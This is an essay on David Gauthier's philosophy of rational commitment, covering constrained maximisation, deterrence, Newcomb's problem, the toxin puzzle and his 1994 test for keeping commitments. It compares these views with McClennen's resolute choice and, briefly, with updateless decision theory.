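# David Gauthier on acting from plans, and its relation to updateless decision theory

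## The problem of costly commitments and Gauthier's answers before 1994

David Gauthier (1932–2023) was a Canadian philosopher who taught at Toronto and, from 1980, at Pittsburgh. His best-known book, *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tries to show that rational people pursuing their own ends would still accept moral constraints. This argument depends on the more general claim that it can be rational for people to carry out a commitment even when breaking it would serve their ends better at the moment of acting. Gauthier worked on this claim from the 1970s to the late 1990s, and over that time he changed his account of which commitments it covers. The claim resembles updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under that theory, an agent should act on the policy that is best by her prior beliefs, without first updating them on what she has since observed. The resemblance is closer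 for some versions of Gauthier's view than for others.

### The harvest

Gauthier's usual illustration comes from David Hume. As Gauthier (1994) tells it in *Assure and Threaten*, two neighbouring farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone. Suppose you are one of them, and your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's in two weeks. She will help you if she expects your help in return. But you are selling the farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where you are unlikely to meet anyone from the district again, and you have no feelings about your neighbour. Once she has helped you, helping her would take work and bring you no benefit.

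Gauthier attaches numbers to a later version of the story, and they fit the simple one too:

| What happens | Worth to you | Worth to your neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each harvests alone | 5 | 9 |
| Each helps the other | 8 | 10 |
| She helps you, you do not help her | 10 | 0 |

If she helps, you will choose between 8 and 10, and you will take the 10. She can work this out. Helping you would leave her with 0, and harvesting alone gives her 9, so she stays at home and you get 5.

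Gauthier stipulates that she is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor liar, so you cannot persuade her with a false assurance that you will help. You cannot give a sincere assurance either, because you would have to intend to help her. You cannot intend to do something while believing that you will have sufficient reason not to do it and that, being rational, you will act on that reason.

The farmer who ends up with 5 is a straightforward maximiser, which means that at each moment he chooses the act with the best expected results from then on. Defenders of this orthodox view of rational choice can reply that the 8 was never available to a rational person, so a rational person who gets 5 has done as well as he could. Gauthier rejects this reply because he thinks being rational doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that a lack of strength or skill does. A rational person chooses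 among the acts open to her on the basis of her reasons. If acting successfully on those reasons leaves her worse off by her own standards, he suspects that the account of her reasons is wrong.

The disagreement is about what to evaluate, and when. Judged ex ante, that is, before the events in question and with the information available then, being the kind of person who returns help is worth 8 to you and being a straightforward maximiser is worth 5. A fortnight later, when your own crops are in, helping your neighbour is worth 8 and leaving is worth 10. Both sets of figures are correct, but the ex ante figures rank dispositions, or whole plans, while the later ones rank single acts. In the 1980s Gauthier proposed that the ranking of dispositions should decide how it is rational to act.

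### Constrained maximisation

In a 1967 paper, Gauthier concluded that considerations of advantage could never by themselves justify accepting a real disadvantage. He said flatly that he had been wrong in *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983), a lecture at Stanford. There he recalled that in about 1965 Howard Sobel had sketched a matrix and told him that he was really talking about the Prisoners' Dilemma. The lecture presents a version of that game in which two players each show a coin. If both show heads, they win $2 each, and if both show tails, they win $1 each. If one shows tails and the other heads, the player showing tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. Tails pays better whatever the other player does, so two straightforward maximisers win $1 each when they could have won $2 each.

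His new argument starts from the fact that how a person chooses affects the situations she meets. Imagine a player who shows heads if she expects the other player to show heads, and tails if she expects tails. Suppose also that each player can tell how the other is disposed to choose. Paired with someone like herself, she gets $2, where a straightforward maximiser would get $1. Paired with a straightforward maximiser, she recognises him, shows tails and gets $1, the same as a straightforward maximiser would get in her place. So she never does worse than a straightforward maximiser and sometimes does better. The argument doesn't depend on reputation, and Gauthier applies it even to someone who knows that she will face such a choice only once in her life.

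*Morals by Agreement* calls this player a constrained maximiser. She keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to keep them, even when breaking them would benefit her more. Gauthier holds that a disposition is rational if no other would give the agent more utility, and that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, quotes Gauthier's summary, which locates rationality in "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions to choose".

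The argument then depends on how well people can detect one another's dispositions. Gauthier takes people to be "translucent", somewhere between transparent and opaque. In the harvest example, suppose your neighbour reads your disposition correctly with probability *p* and acts on her reading. As a constrained maximiser you get 8 when she reads you correctly and 5 when she does not, for an expected payoff of 5 + 3*p*. As a straightforward maximiser you get 5 when she reads you correctly and 10 when she does not, for an expected payoff of 10 − 5*p*. The constrained disposition does better only if *p* is greater than 5/8. In the coin game the threshold also depends on how many cooperators there are and how well the cooperator herself can spot a cheat. Gauthier grants that these are empirical matters, though he expects cooperators to work at recognising one another and spotting cheats.

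Parfit points out that a person would do even better by seeming trustworthy while remaining a straightforward maximiser, and some people can surely manage this. Gauthier's principle implies that they should fake trustworthiness. His argument therefore applies only to people who cannot count on deceiving others, though that may still be most people.

A different objection, which Parfit credits to Shelly Kagan, concerns the logic of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier at first used the orthodox theory to choose a disposition and then concluded that the orthodox theory was false. But if the orthodox theory is true, its rival is false, and if the orthodox theory is false, its recommendation gives the rival no support. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, answers with Gauthier's distinction between parametric choices, in which the agent treats her environment as fixed, and strategic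 choices, in which other people respond to her. The two theories give the same advice about parametric choices, and picking a disposition can be one of them. So the orthodox theory could be right about that choice and wrong about what to do once your neighbour has helped. The reply seems to work, but Dean admits that it leaves open the larger question of why it should count against a theory of rationality that people who follow it do badly.

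### Deterrence and the prior-judgement rule

Keeping the harvest agreement leaves you better off than if you had never made it, with a payoff of 8 rather than 5. Carrying out a threat does not, because you do it only when the threat has failed, and it then adds to the damage. Gauthier nevertheless defended threats in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984).

In a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a nuclear power wants only to minimize harm. It can probably prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, but a bluff would not work. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will only cause more deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 100, an unanswered attack 0, and an attack followed by retaliation −50, and that the sincere threat cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 10%. The expected value is 50 without the threat and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 with it.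 Forming the intention is therefore the better choice, but once an attack has happened, retaliating lowers the outcome from 0 to −50.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, breaks Gauthier's case for retaliating into steps. Forming the intention to retaliate maximises expected utility, so it is rational to form it. Nobody can rationally intend an act that it would be irrational to perform, so retaliating is rational too. Gauthier infers that the act is rational because the intention is, but one could as easily argue in reverse that the intention is irrational because retaliating is pointless.

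Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, held that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfil it. These judgments are consistent because they concern different acts on different days. Gauthier had objected that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit replied that the policy requires only the intention, and that the resulting acts are unwelcome side-effects. The disputed premise is that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. The harvest story gives this premise some support, since a clear-headed farmer does seem unable to intend what he expects to reject. But the story concerns which intentions a person can form, and it might show only that a person cannot make the threat sincerely.

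Gauthier's defence of deterrence rests on a rule for deciding, when the time comes, whether to carry out a commitment. He doesn't name it, so this report calls it the "prior-judgement rule". If you still think that making the commitment was rational given what you knew then, you carry it out, even if you now know that you would have done better never to have made it. Bad luck that you had already allowed for does not release you. Gauthier allows release only if your circumstances turn out quite different from those you envisaged, or if you decide that you lacked good reason to commit yourself at the time.

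His numerical version of the harvest example shows why someone might want such a strict rule. After your neighbour has helped you, there is a 20% chance that returning her help will leave you with 0 instead of 8. Beforehand, the deal is still worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, which is more than the 5 you get alone. If you offered to help her only if your luck wasn't bad, she could expect only 0.8 × 10, or 8, which is less than the 9 she gets without you. She will therefore help you only if you assure her unconditionally that you will return her help. If the bad luck comes, the prior-judgement rule requires you to help her and take the 0, although you could get 10 by not helping.

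Critics doubted that Gauthier's own principle supports this strictness. Mark Vorobej, whose argument MacIntosh reports, observed that a retaliatory disposition is the best one to have before an attack but not after it. If rational acts express the best disposition, it is unclear why they should not express the one that is best now. Gauthier answered that the agent had already weighed the chance of failure when she chose her disposition, and that weighing it again counts it twice. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing, because the earlier choice could deter an attack and the later one cannot. Dean sides with Gauthier on policies in general, arguing that if a policy is the best one for some situation, it is perverse to say that the mere arrival of that situation makes it the wrong policy. The two sides agree about every payoff but disagree about whether news that an agent had allowed for in advance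 should change what she does.

### Newcomb's problem

The same conflict appears without threats or promises in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Dorst's version in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, you face an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable Predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected you to take both. A straightforward maximiser takes both, because his choice can't change the contents and the open box adds $1,000 either way. The Predictor will almost always have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, in which case the maximiser gets only $1,000.

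In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same, with each prisoner's choice serving as a prediction of the other's. He didn't think this supported cooperation, since he thought it rational to "rat" in the Prisoners' Dilemma and to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The harvest case has much the same structure, with your neighbour as the Predictor and her help as the million. It is harder for Gauthier in one respect, because you already know that she has helped you when you choose, whereas in Newcomb's problem you choose without seeing what is in the closed box.

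Gauthier took up Newcomb's problem in "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" (1989). Someone disposed to take one box can expect about a million dollars, and someone disposed to take both can expect about a thousand. One-boxing is therefore the rational disposition and, by Gauthier's principle about dispositions, taking one box is the rational act. Dean sees hints in the paper of a better argument than the argument that an act is rational if the intention behind it is. Gauthier borrows Parfit's idea that a theory of rationality has an "aim". One can then keep the orthodox aim, that the agent do as well as possible, and ask which policy of choice best serves it. That policy need not be to pursue the aim directly with every act.

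### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Derek Parfit thought that a single example was enough to sink the principle. He first published it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and his later restatement runs as follows:

1. If you acquired a disposition because you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better, it is rational to act on it. (This is the principle under test.)
2. You share a desert island with a man who has a bomb. By regularly threatening to explode it, he hopes to make you his slave. Each of you can read the other's dispositions.
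3. Your only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, since he will then see no point in making them. You reasonably expect this disposition to be best for you, and you acquire it.
4. In a momentary lapse he threatens you all the same: give him a coconut or he will blow you both to pieces. You know that he will do it.
5. By the principle, it is rational to keep the coconut and die.

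Parfit finds the conclusion absurd and rejects the principle. In his view, it was rational to acquire the disposition but is irrational to act on it now. One could instead acquire a disposition to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be fatal, but a bomb owner who could detect this disposition would then make only fatal threats. Gauthier noted that any such qualification might lower the disposition's ex ante value. Exceptions would also spread to other dispositions, and a person who drops her dispositions whenever they become burdensome is no use as a harvesting partner. Parfit concedes that the principle has some appeal for promises, where someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to remain so when it becomes a burden. He sees no such appeal in dying for a disposition that has already failed.

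Gauthier accepted the conclusion rather than treating threats as a special case. "We are unmoved," he wrote in *Morals by Agreement*. He could hardly do otherwise under the prior-judgement rule, since the islander knew the risk of a lapse and was right to take it. Gauthier held this view until he revised it in 1994.

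## "Assure and Threaten" (1994): when a commitment should be carried out

In "Assure and Threaten", Gauthier still holds that a rational farmer returns her neighbour's help, but he no longer thinks a rational person carries out a threat that has failed. Both conclusions follow from a new rule about when to keep a commitment. The agent still asks whether she was right to commit herself given what she knew then, as under the prior-judgement rule, but she now also considers how the commitment has turned out.

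### Reasons that come from a whole course of action

In the harvest story, you can give your neighbour a sincere assurance only if you expect to have sufficient reason to help her when the time comes. The consequences of helping her cannot give you that reason, because by then helping her only makes you worse off. Gauthier infers that the reason must come from the whole course of action (giving the assurance, getting her help and returning it), which is the best course you can choose.

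A person would do better still by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. Gauthier grants that she can do both if she changes her mind. But she can't choose both together, because choosing to give a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it.

Gauthier argues that you can't sincerely say today that you will help in a fortnight if you know that the burden of helping will then rightly lead you to refuse. This is his answer to the objection that reasons can change in strength, so that perhaps the whole course of action matters most when you give the assurance and the burden of helping matters most a fortnight later. He thinks you would foresee that change when you gave the assurance.

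The argument so far shows that you need a special kind of reason to get the 8, but not that you have one. A straightforward maximiser could accept this and conclude that a rational person who knows herself well can't give the assurance. Gauthier even concedes that if an act is irrational, this can make it impossible to do something else, such as sincerely promise to perform it. So he needs a separate argument that returning help is rational.

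### Making oneself irrational

Gauthier's opponent has another way to get the 8. The opponent says that returning help is irrational, but that it is rational to convince yourself that it isn't. With that false belief, you could give the assurance sincerely. Gauthier suggests that Parfit might hold this view, which treats reasons for acting much as we ordinarily treat beliefs. Someone might be happier believing a falsehood, and might have good reason to get herself to believe it, but it would still be false.

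Gauthier rejects the comparison. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. The opponent assumes a similar standard for acts, which Gauthier calls "success": an act is successful if, when the agent performs it, no alternative would make her life go better. Gauthier questions why a way of deliberating should be judged by whether it picks out successful acts. The agent cares about how well her life goes, and her way of deliberating affects that partly through the acts it makes possible. Someone whose deliberation will lead her to return help can give assurances that a straightforward maximiser can't. Gauthier therefore counts a way of deliberating as rational if using it, with all its effects, makes the agent's life go best. An act is rational if such deliberation would select it.

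Gauthier notes that his opponent should recommend the same thinking that Gauthier calls rational, even though the opponent calls it irrational, so the two sides partly agree. He objects that the opponent's account makes rational deliberation defeat the agent's own aim, when an account without this defect is available. He does not accuse the opponent of inconsistency. His objection won't persuade someone who thinks that a way of deliberating can be useful without being correct.

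### The 1994 test

To work out which commitments a rational person keeps, Gauthier asks whether an act is "intentionally compatible" with the agent's earlier acts, meaning that she could have intended it all along and still performed them. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a ticket to Boston, since you could have bought the ticket while intending to stay at home. But refusing to help your neighbour is incompatible with having sincerely assured her that you would.

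Breaking a commitment is sometimes rational, so the simplest rule, to choose the best act among those compatible with what you have already done, is wrong. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an interview that matters greatly to your future. The meeting matters little to either of you. Breaking the promise is plainly rational, even though it is incompatible with having made it.

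Gauthier next considers letting only *rational* earlier acts bind you. This frees you from the foolish promise, but also from debts. Say you offer $100 for an object when you should have realised that the owner would take $50. She hands it over, and she can neither make you pay nor damage your reputation. Your offer was irrationally high, so under the amended rule you could keep both the object and the money. Gauthier thinks this is clearly wrong. If sellers knew that you paid only when you still thought your offer was the best you could have made, they would be foolish to deal with you, and you would miss purchases worth making even at the higher price.

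The two cases differ in how you would have fared with no commitment at all. You would have been better off making no promise to meet, but you are better off buying the object for $100 than not buying it. This comparison is the core of the 1994 test:

1. Check whether any earlier commitment is incompatible with some of the acts now open to you. If none is, do whatever is now best.
2. Otherwise, find the best act that is compatible with your commitments, and estimate how well your life will go if you perform it. Call this *K*, for keeping.
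3. Estimate how well your life would have gone if you had made no such commitment. Call this *N*, for none.
4. If *K* is at least as great as *N*, keep the commitment.
5. If *K* is less than *N*, set the commitment aside and choose the best of all the acts now open to you.

Suppose the object is worth $120 to you. Paying leaves you $20 ahead, and making no offer would have left you where you started, so you pay, although keeping the money would leave you $120 ahead. The $70 you could have gained by offering $50 is irrelevant, because *N* leaves out alternative commitments as well as the one you made. With the foolish promise, *K* is lower than *N*, so you skip the meeting. You might still keep a commitment that fails the test. If going back on a foolish offer would damage your reputation enough to be worse than losing the money, paying may be the best act available.

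You estimate both *K* and *N* with the information you have when the time comes to act. This is the main difference from the prior-judgement rule.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is a purer case than the harvest because nobody else needs your help. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes then that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and what you do in the morning has no effect on the money. Kavka thought drinking would be irrational, since by then it would bring you only a day's illness. But if you know this at midnight, you can't form the intention, so you don't get the million.

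Under the 1994 test, *K* is a million dollars and a day's illness, and *N* is neither. You prefer the million with the illness, so you drink. You can also form the intention to drink, because you know beforehand that you will have sufficient reason to do it. The philosopher Michael Bratman disagrees with this solution.

Gauthier supports this claim with a gruesome alternative. Just before midnight, someone could tie you to a couch and put a tube in your mouth, with a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof that you intended to drink, you would presumably agree to it for a million dollars, despite the unpleasant night. Deciding to drink the toxin would get you the same million without being tied up, so Gauthier concludes that it must be rational too.

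Gauthier's opponent can agree that making up your mind to drink would be rational, if you could do it, and still deny that drinking is rational. You make your only choice on the couch, when it benefits you, and have nothing left to decide in the morning. Gauthier anticipates this reply and repeats his earlier complaint that such an agent has to outwit her own rationality. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". The couch example helps show how much an agent can lose by being unable to form an intention, but it adds little to the argument that drinking is rational.

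### Why threats normally fail

Gauthier illustrates threats with another farming story. Your neighbour's farm lies beyond yours on a lane to the public road, and the two of you have always shared the upkeep of the stretch you both use. She proposes to stop, reasoning that you will have to maintain it anyway. You threaten to let the lane fall into disrepair if she does. Suppose shared upkeep is worth 8 to you, maintaining the lane alone 5, and having no usable lane 0.

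If she stops despite your threat, carrying it out gives you a *K* of 0. Without the threat you would have maintained the lane alone, so *N* is 5, and you should go on maintaining it. You should normally not carry out other failed threats either, because a threat, as Gauthier defines it, commits you to something worse for you than giving in. Unlike an assurance, which you have to carry out once the other person has done her part, a threat has to be carried out only when it hasn't worked. By the same reasoning, Parfit's islander should hand over the coconut, provided that death is worse for him than the slavery he would have faced otherwise.

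A rational person who can foresee all this can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier acknowledged that his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence was therefore mistaken, which he found embarrassing but not wholly unwelcome. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, placed Gauthier's new position close to Kavka's view that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate even though no fully rational and moral person is able to form it.

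### What to do after bad luck

The test has a less welcome result when the harvest deal carries a 20% chance of bad luck. Beforehand, the deal is still worth 6.4 to you, against 5 for harvesting alone. But if the bad luck comes, *K* is 0 and *N* is 5, so you should not return your neighbour's help. You know this in advance, so you can't sincerely give her an unconditional assurance. A promise to help only if your luck is good won't persuade her to help you, so you harvest alone and get 5.

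Gauthier considers going back to the prior-judgement rule because it would have secured the 6.4. He decides against it because an agent whose commitment turns out badly has learned that making it left them worse off, and carrying it out would disregard that knowledge. This applies to a failed threat even if you foresaw the exact situation and thought failure likely. When your neighbour comes to help you with an ordinary harvest, by contrast, you learn only that your assurance has worked as you hoped.

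Gauthier says the failed threatener has discovered that she was wrong to think the threat was her best course of action. But the threat's failure does not seem to show this. She thought it was her best bet, and the best available bet can still lose, a possibility she had already allowed for. His argument therefore also needs the premise that a person's reasons must connect her act with how well her life will go, judged by what she knows when she acts. He states this assumption at the end of the paper, but someone who favours the prior-judgement rule would deny it.

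MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, says it is a tough call which rule is more intuitive. The new rule protects a superpower from the unlikely disaster of having to retaliate, but leaves it unable to deter an attack. In the deterrence example with invented figures, an agent who follows the 1994 test can expect 50, whereas the sincere threat would have given her 85. MacIntosh also points out that anyone who keeps an assurance gives up an advantage, just as a retaliator does, but he finds that the person who keeps her assurance has the consolation of knowing she is better off than if she had never given it.

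### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier tries to recover some of the lost opportunities by turning to policies, which are general intentions covering many assurances or threats. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. On one occasion retaliating may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But its managers should now compare their position with one in which the firm had never had the policy, and that comparison includes the policy's benefits on other occasions.

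Suppose you are not moving to Florida and can make the risky harvest deal every year. A good year leaves you 3 better off than harvesting alone and a bad year 5 worse off, so the average gain is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5, or 1.4 a year. After two good years and a bad one, you are still 1 ahead, and you return your neighbour's help. If the first year is bad, you are 5 behind, but you should still help her if you can expect at least four more years of the deal, since their average gain of 4 × 1.4, or 5.6, is more than the 5 you lost.

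Gauthier rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who made them if she carried them out. Even if such a threat has only a tiny chance of failing and looks worthwhile beforehand, carrying it out after a failure would do her more harm than all the good her policy has done or could be expected to do. She would then do better to abandon the policy, so she can't sincerely adopt one that includes such a threat. The nuclear threats that Gauthier had defended in 1984 would seem to be apocalyptic. He adds that fully rational people might not make threats at all, because the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

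Under the 1994 test, a rational person can't make an apocalyptic threat, even when it might be the only thing that would save her from serious misfortune. Gauthier admits that no account of reasons can ensure that someone who follows it does best as judged from every point in her life. She has to pass up some commitments that look best beforehand if she follows the 1994 test, but under the prior-judgement rule she may have to persist in a course that she can see is leading to disaster.

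The appeal to policies may also fail. Finkelstein's *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999) reports an objection by the philosopher Joe Mintoff, which she says Gauthier came to accept in an unpublished manuscript. Before a policy has produced any benefits, nothing guarantees that it ever will. In the yearly harvest deal, three bad years at the start would put you 15 behind, and if only seven years remained, you could expect to recover only 9.8. You would then be right to stop, and your neighbour can foresee this from the beginning, so the policy has the same defect as the single risky assurance.

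If Mintoff is right, the test excludes every threat and also every assurance that might turn out badly. Finkelstein concludes that the important division is between risky and sure plans, and that threats just happen to be risky. *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk* (Finkelstein 2013) returns to the same difficulty with assurances. One of her earlier examples is a toxin lottery, in which intending to drink a milder toxin gives you a one-in-a-hundred chance of the million. At midnight you learn that you have lost. Under the 1994 test you should not drink, although you should in Kavka's original puzzle, even though drinking makes no difference to the money in either case.

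Finkelstein's remedy is to count a chance of a benefit as itself a benefit, which you have received even if the hoped-for result never comes. She notes that American courts have sometimes compensated patients for a lost chance of recovery. On her account, it is rational to carry out a failed threat if the added chance of success was worth more than the full loss from carrying it out. In the deterrence example, the threat made peace 40 percentage points more likely, and peace is worth 100, so the added chance was worth 40. The agent would lose 50 by retaliating, so she should not retaliate. If she would lose only 30, she should, whereas under the 1994 test, without the appeal to policies, she should not retaliate however small the loss. But a lottery ticket is worth nothing after it has lost, and someone who accepts Gauthier's argument about new knowledge has little reason to keep counting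 the chance as a benefit once the threat has failed.

Gauthier later moved further from orthodox theory. Hurley explains, in a review of *Rational Deliberation*, a collection of his papers, that Gauthier gave up maximisation in favour of Pareto-optimality, which means seeking outcomes where nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

### MacIntosh's objections

MacIntosh argues that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose an agent who can't sincerely threaten to retaliate could have someone brainwash her into wanting revenge. She could then make the threat, and her life would probably go better. According to MacIntosh, the theory recommends the brainwashing because refusing it would be self-damaging, and forbids it because it would produce an irrational intention.

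Gauthier could reply that an agent may cause herself to have such an intention, but can't form it by rational deliberation. He accepts precommitments such as tying oneself to a couch. This reply removes the contradiction but somewhat weakens his position, because the agent must again outwit her own rationality, which was his complaint against Kavka.

Even safe assurances face what MacIntosh calls the "reversion problem". Your intention to return help is useful because it persuades your neighbour to help you. Once she has helped, intending not to help her would be more useful. If it is rational to have whichever intention serves you best, you should now switch, and she will foresee this and stay at home. Gauthier once answered in correspondence that a person whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that her commitments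 were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. His own solution is for the agent to come to care more about keeping her promise than about her original goals, so that keeping it is the best way to get what she now wants.

The test itself provides a better reply. When you apply it, you ask which acts are compatible with the assurance you gave, not which intention to have now, and a new intention to leave for Florida doesn't make leaving compatible with that assurance. *K* is 8 and *N* is 5, so you help. This answers the objection as MacIntosh puts it, but he could ask instead why you should keep using the test after it has brought you your neighbour's help. Gauthier recommended it because people who deliberate this way do better. But the prior-judgement rule is better for them when judged beforehand, since it gets them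 6.4 rather than 5 in the risky harvest, and straightforward maximisation is better when judged after the neighbour has helped, since it gets them 10 rather than 8. To defend the 1994 test against both alternatives, Gauthier needs some reason for it besides its benefits to the people who use it.

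## Resolute choice: McClennen's theory and Gauthier's 1997 response

Edward McClennen, an American philosopher, reached a view much like Gauthier's from a different starting point. He asked how a person should choose over time if her preferences may change between making a plan and carrying it out. In a note to "Assure and Threaten", Gauthier called McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) "groundbreaking" but did not discuss it. He discussed it in "Resolute Choice and Rational Deliberation" (1997), defending resolute choice but setting a limit on it.

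### Three ways to handle a change of preference

Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, gives a small example. Irene wants to go on a diet, but she knows that when the time comes she will want to give it up. She can have her dentist wire her jaw shut beforehand. If she doesn't, she will have to choose later between sticking to the diet and abandoning it. Piper gives each outcome two values:

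| Outcome | Worth to Irene when she plans | Worth to Irene when tempted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She sticks to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| She has her jaw wired | 4 | 1 |
| She abandons the diet | 1 | 5 |

A myopic chooser picks the plan that now looks best and later does whatever she then prefers. Irene would leave her jaw unwired, intending to diet, and then give up the diet, which is the worst result by the standards she used when planning.

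A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and adopts only plans that her later self would follow anyway. Irene would see that she is going to abandon the diet. That leaves her with options worth 4 and 1, so she would have her jaw wired. Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because she adopted it. Irene would leave her jaw alone and stick to the diet, which is worth 5.

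Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out three requirements that McClennen used to compare these ways of choosing:

- **Dynamic consistency:** a plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable at each later step, unless the agent learns something new.
- **Normal and extensive form coincidence:** the agent aims for the same outcome whether she can settle the matter in one choice or needs several.
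- **Separability:** at each step, the agent treats her remaining options as if she were facing them for the first time.

Irene can't meet all three conditions. If she is myopic, she drops her plan although she has learned nothing new. If she is sophisticated, she has her jaw wired, although she would choose the diet if she could settle the matter with a single choice. If she is resolute, she gives up separability, because someone who faced the same choice without having made a plan would abandon the diet. Gauthier's straightforward maximiser assumes separability when he refuses to help a neighbour who has already helped him.

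### McClennen's case for resolve

On the orthodox view, a plan is feasible only if the agent will want to take each step when she reaches it. She therefore fits her present choice to the later choices she expects to make. On McClennen's view, she instead settles on a plan and fits her later choices to it. He accepts that unforeseen circumstances can make it rational to drop the plan.

His argument for resolve is pragmatic. A resolute person doesn't have to restrict her own options in advance or pay someone else to enforce an agreement. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, quotes his condition for being resolute: both the present and the future self would otherwise miss out on benefits. Irene meets this condition, since she prefers the diet to a wired jaw both when she plans (5 against 4) and when she is tempted (3 against 1). The harvest case has the same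 structure, since returning your neighbour's help still leaves you better off than harvesting alone.

The difficulty is that when Irene is tempted, her jaw is free whatever she does, so she is choosing between 3 and 5, no longer between the diet and a wired jaw. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at having escaped the wire could motivate her to keep to the diet. They might, but giving up is still the better option by these figures.

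McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, answers instead that a rational person's preferences among acts can depend on the context in which she chooses. The 3 and the 5 rank outcomes apart from how Irene reached them. As someone carrying out a plan, she prefers sticking to it, so she never acts against her preferences among acts at the time. McClennen therefore thought it might be misleading to call such a person a constrained maximiser. His answer keeps the usual link between preference and choice, but it assumes that having a plan can change what a rational person prefers to do, which his opponents deny.

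McClennen's condition gives Gauthier some support against the prior-judgement rule. If the bad luck comes in the risky harvest, your later self gains nothing by keeping the assurance. Read strictly, the condition is then not met, so you needn't keep it. The 1994 test gives the same result. These results fit the idea that a plan should be worth having from the standpoint of both the person who made it and the person who must carry it out.

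McClennen also considered people who never made a plan. In a footnote in his 1990 book, which Piper quotes in the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he says that such a person may still treat as relevant "what one would have resolved to do at some antecedent point" if she had considered the matter. According to Piper, McClennen endorses this idea but resists separating resolute choice from its practical benefits.

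It is hard to use the benefits of resolving to justify following a resolution you never made. If Irene never planned to diet, no resolution has spared her a wired jaw, so her later self has not benefited from one. A hypothetical resolution could benefit her only if something else depended on what she would have resolved, as the money in Newcomb's problem might. Gauthier's 1994 test does not count hypothetical resolutions, so if you have made no commitment, you do whatever is now best.

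### Gauthier's limit on resolve

This account of Gauthier's 1997 paper relies on Uzan-Milofsky's reading, which cites the paper page by page. Gauthier thought McClennen's condition was too weak. A person makes plans based on her present concerns, and if those concerns have changed by the time she acts, he saw no reason why she should still act on the old ones.

An example that Verbeek takes from the paper shows the problem. Mark is a young boy who finds girls "totally yucky". He has noticed that slightly older boys become infatuated with girls and expects the same to happen to him. He could avoid it by going to an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate. His preferences have the same pattern as Irene's. He would most like to stay at his local school and keep away from girls, and the boarding school is his second choice. Later he will want to be around girls, but he will presumably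 still prefer his local school without them to the boarding school. By McClennen's condition, then, he should resolve to avoid girls and keep to it after he comes to like them, which hardly anyone would advise.

Gauthier separates such cases by when a person has a preference. Her "proximate" preferences are those she has when a choice is imminent, and her "vanishing-point" preferences are those she acknowledges when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains the psychology behind this difference. People value a reward more as it gets closer, so a small reward can briefly look better than a larger, later one. Someone may always plan to save for retirement yet prefer one more small indulgence each time she could save. Irene's wish to abandon her diet is plausibly of this kind. Mark's interest in girls is not, because he will have it even when no girl is nearby.

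Resolute choice means acting on vanishing-point preferences. Gauthier holds that this is rational only while the proximate preference stays below the "threshold of immediacy". To test this, the agent imagines at the moment of choice that she must either resist this preference or give in to every proximate preference of the same strength. If she would rather resist, the preference is below the threshold and she should keep to her plan, but if she would rather give in every time, she may act on the preference.

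Uzan-Milofsky illustrates this with Michelle, who wants to be slim but passes a bakery on her way to work. Suppose that the same craving will strike on 100 mornings, and that each cake does 1 unit of harm to her figure. Outside the shop, today's cake is worth 5 to her, and each of the other 99 is worth 0.2 because it is further off. Eating only today's cake would leave her 4 better off. But all 100 cakes are worth 24.8 and do 100 units of harm, so she would rather resist them all, and she should walk past. If today's cake were worth 90 to her, all 100 would be worth 109.8, and the craving would be above the threshold. If she could foresee a craving that strong, she would do better to be sophisticated and take a longer route.

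This is close to Gauthier's 1994 treatment of policies, where an agent weighs one occasion together with others like it. In both accounts, the agent makes the comparison when she has to act. Michelle keeps to her plan because she can still see, outside the bakery, that she wouldn't want to give in every time. She isn't deferring to what she thought at home before the craving began.

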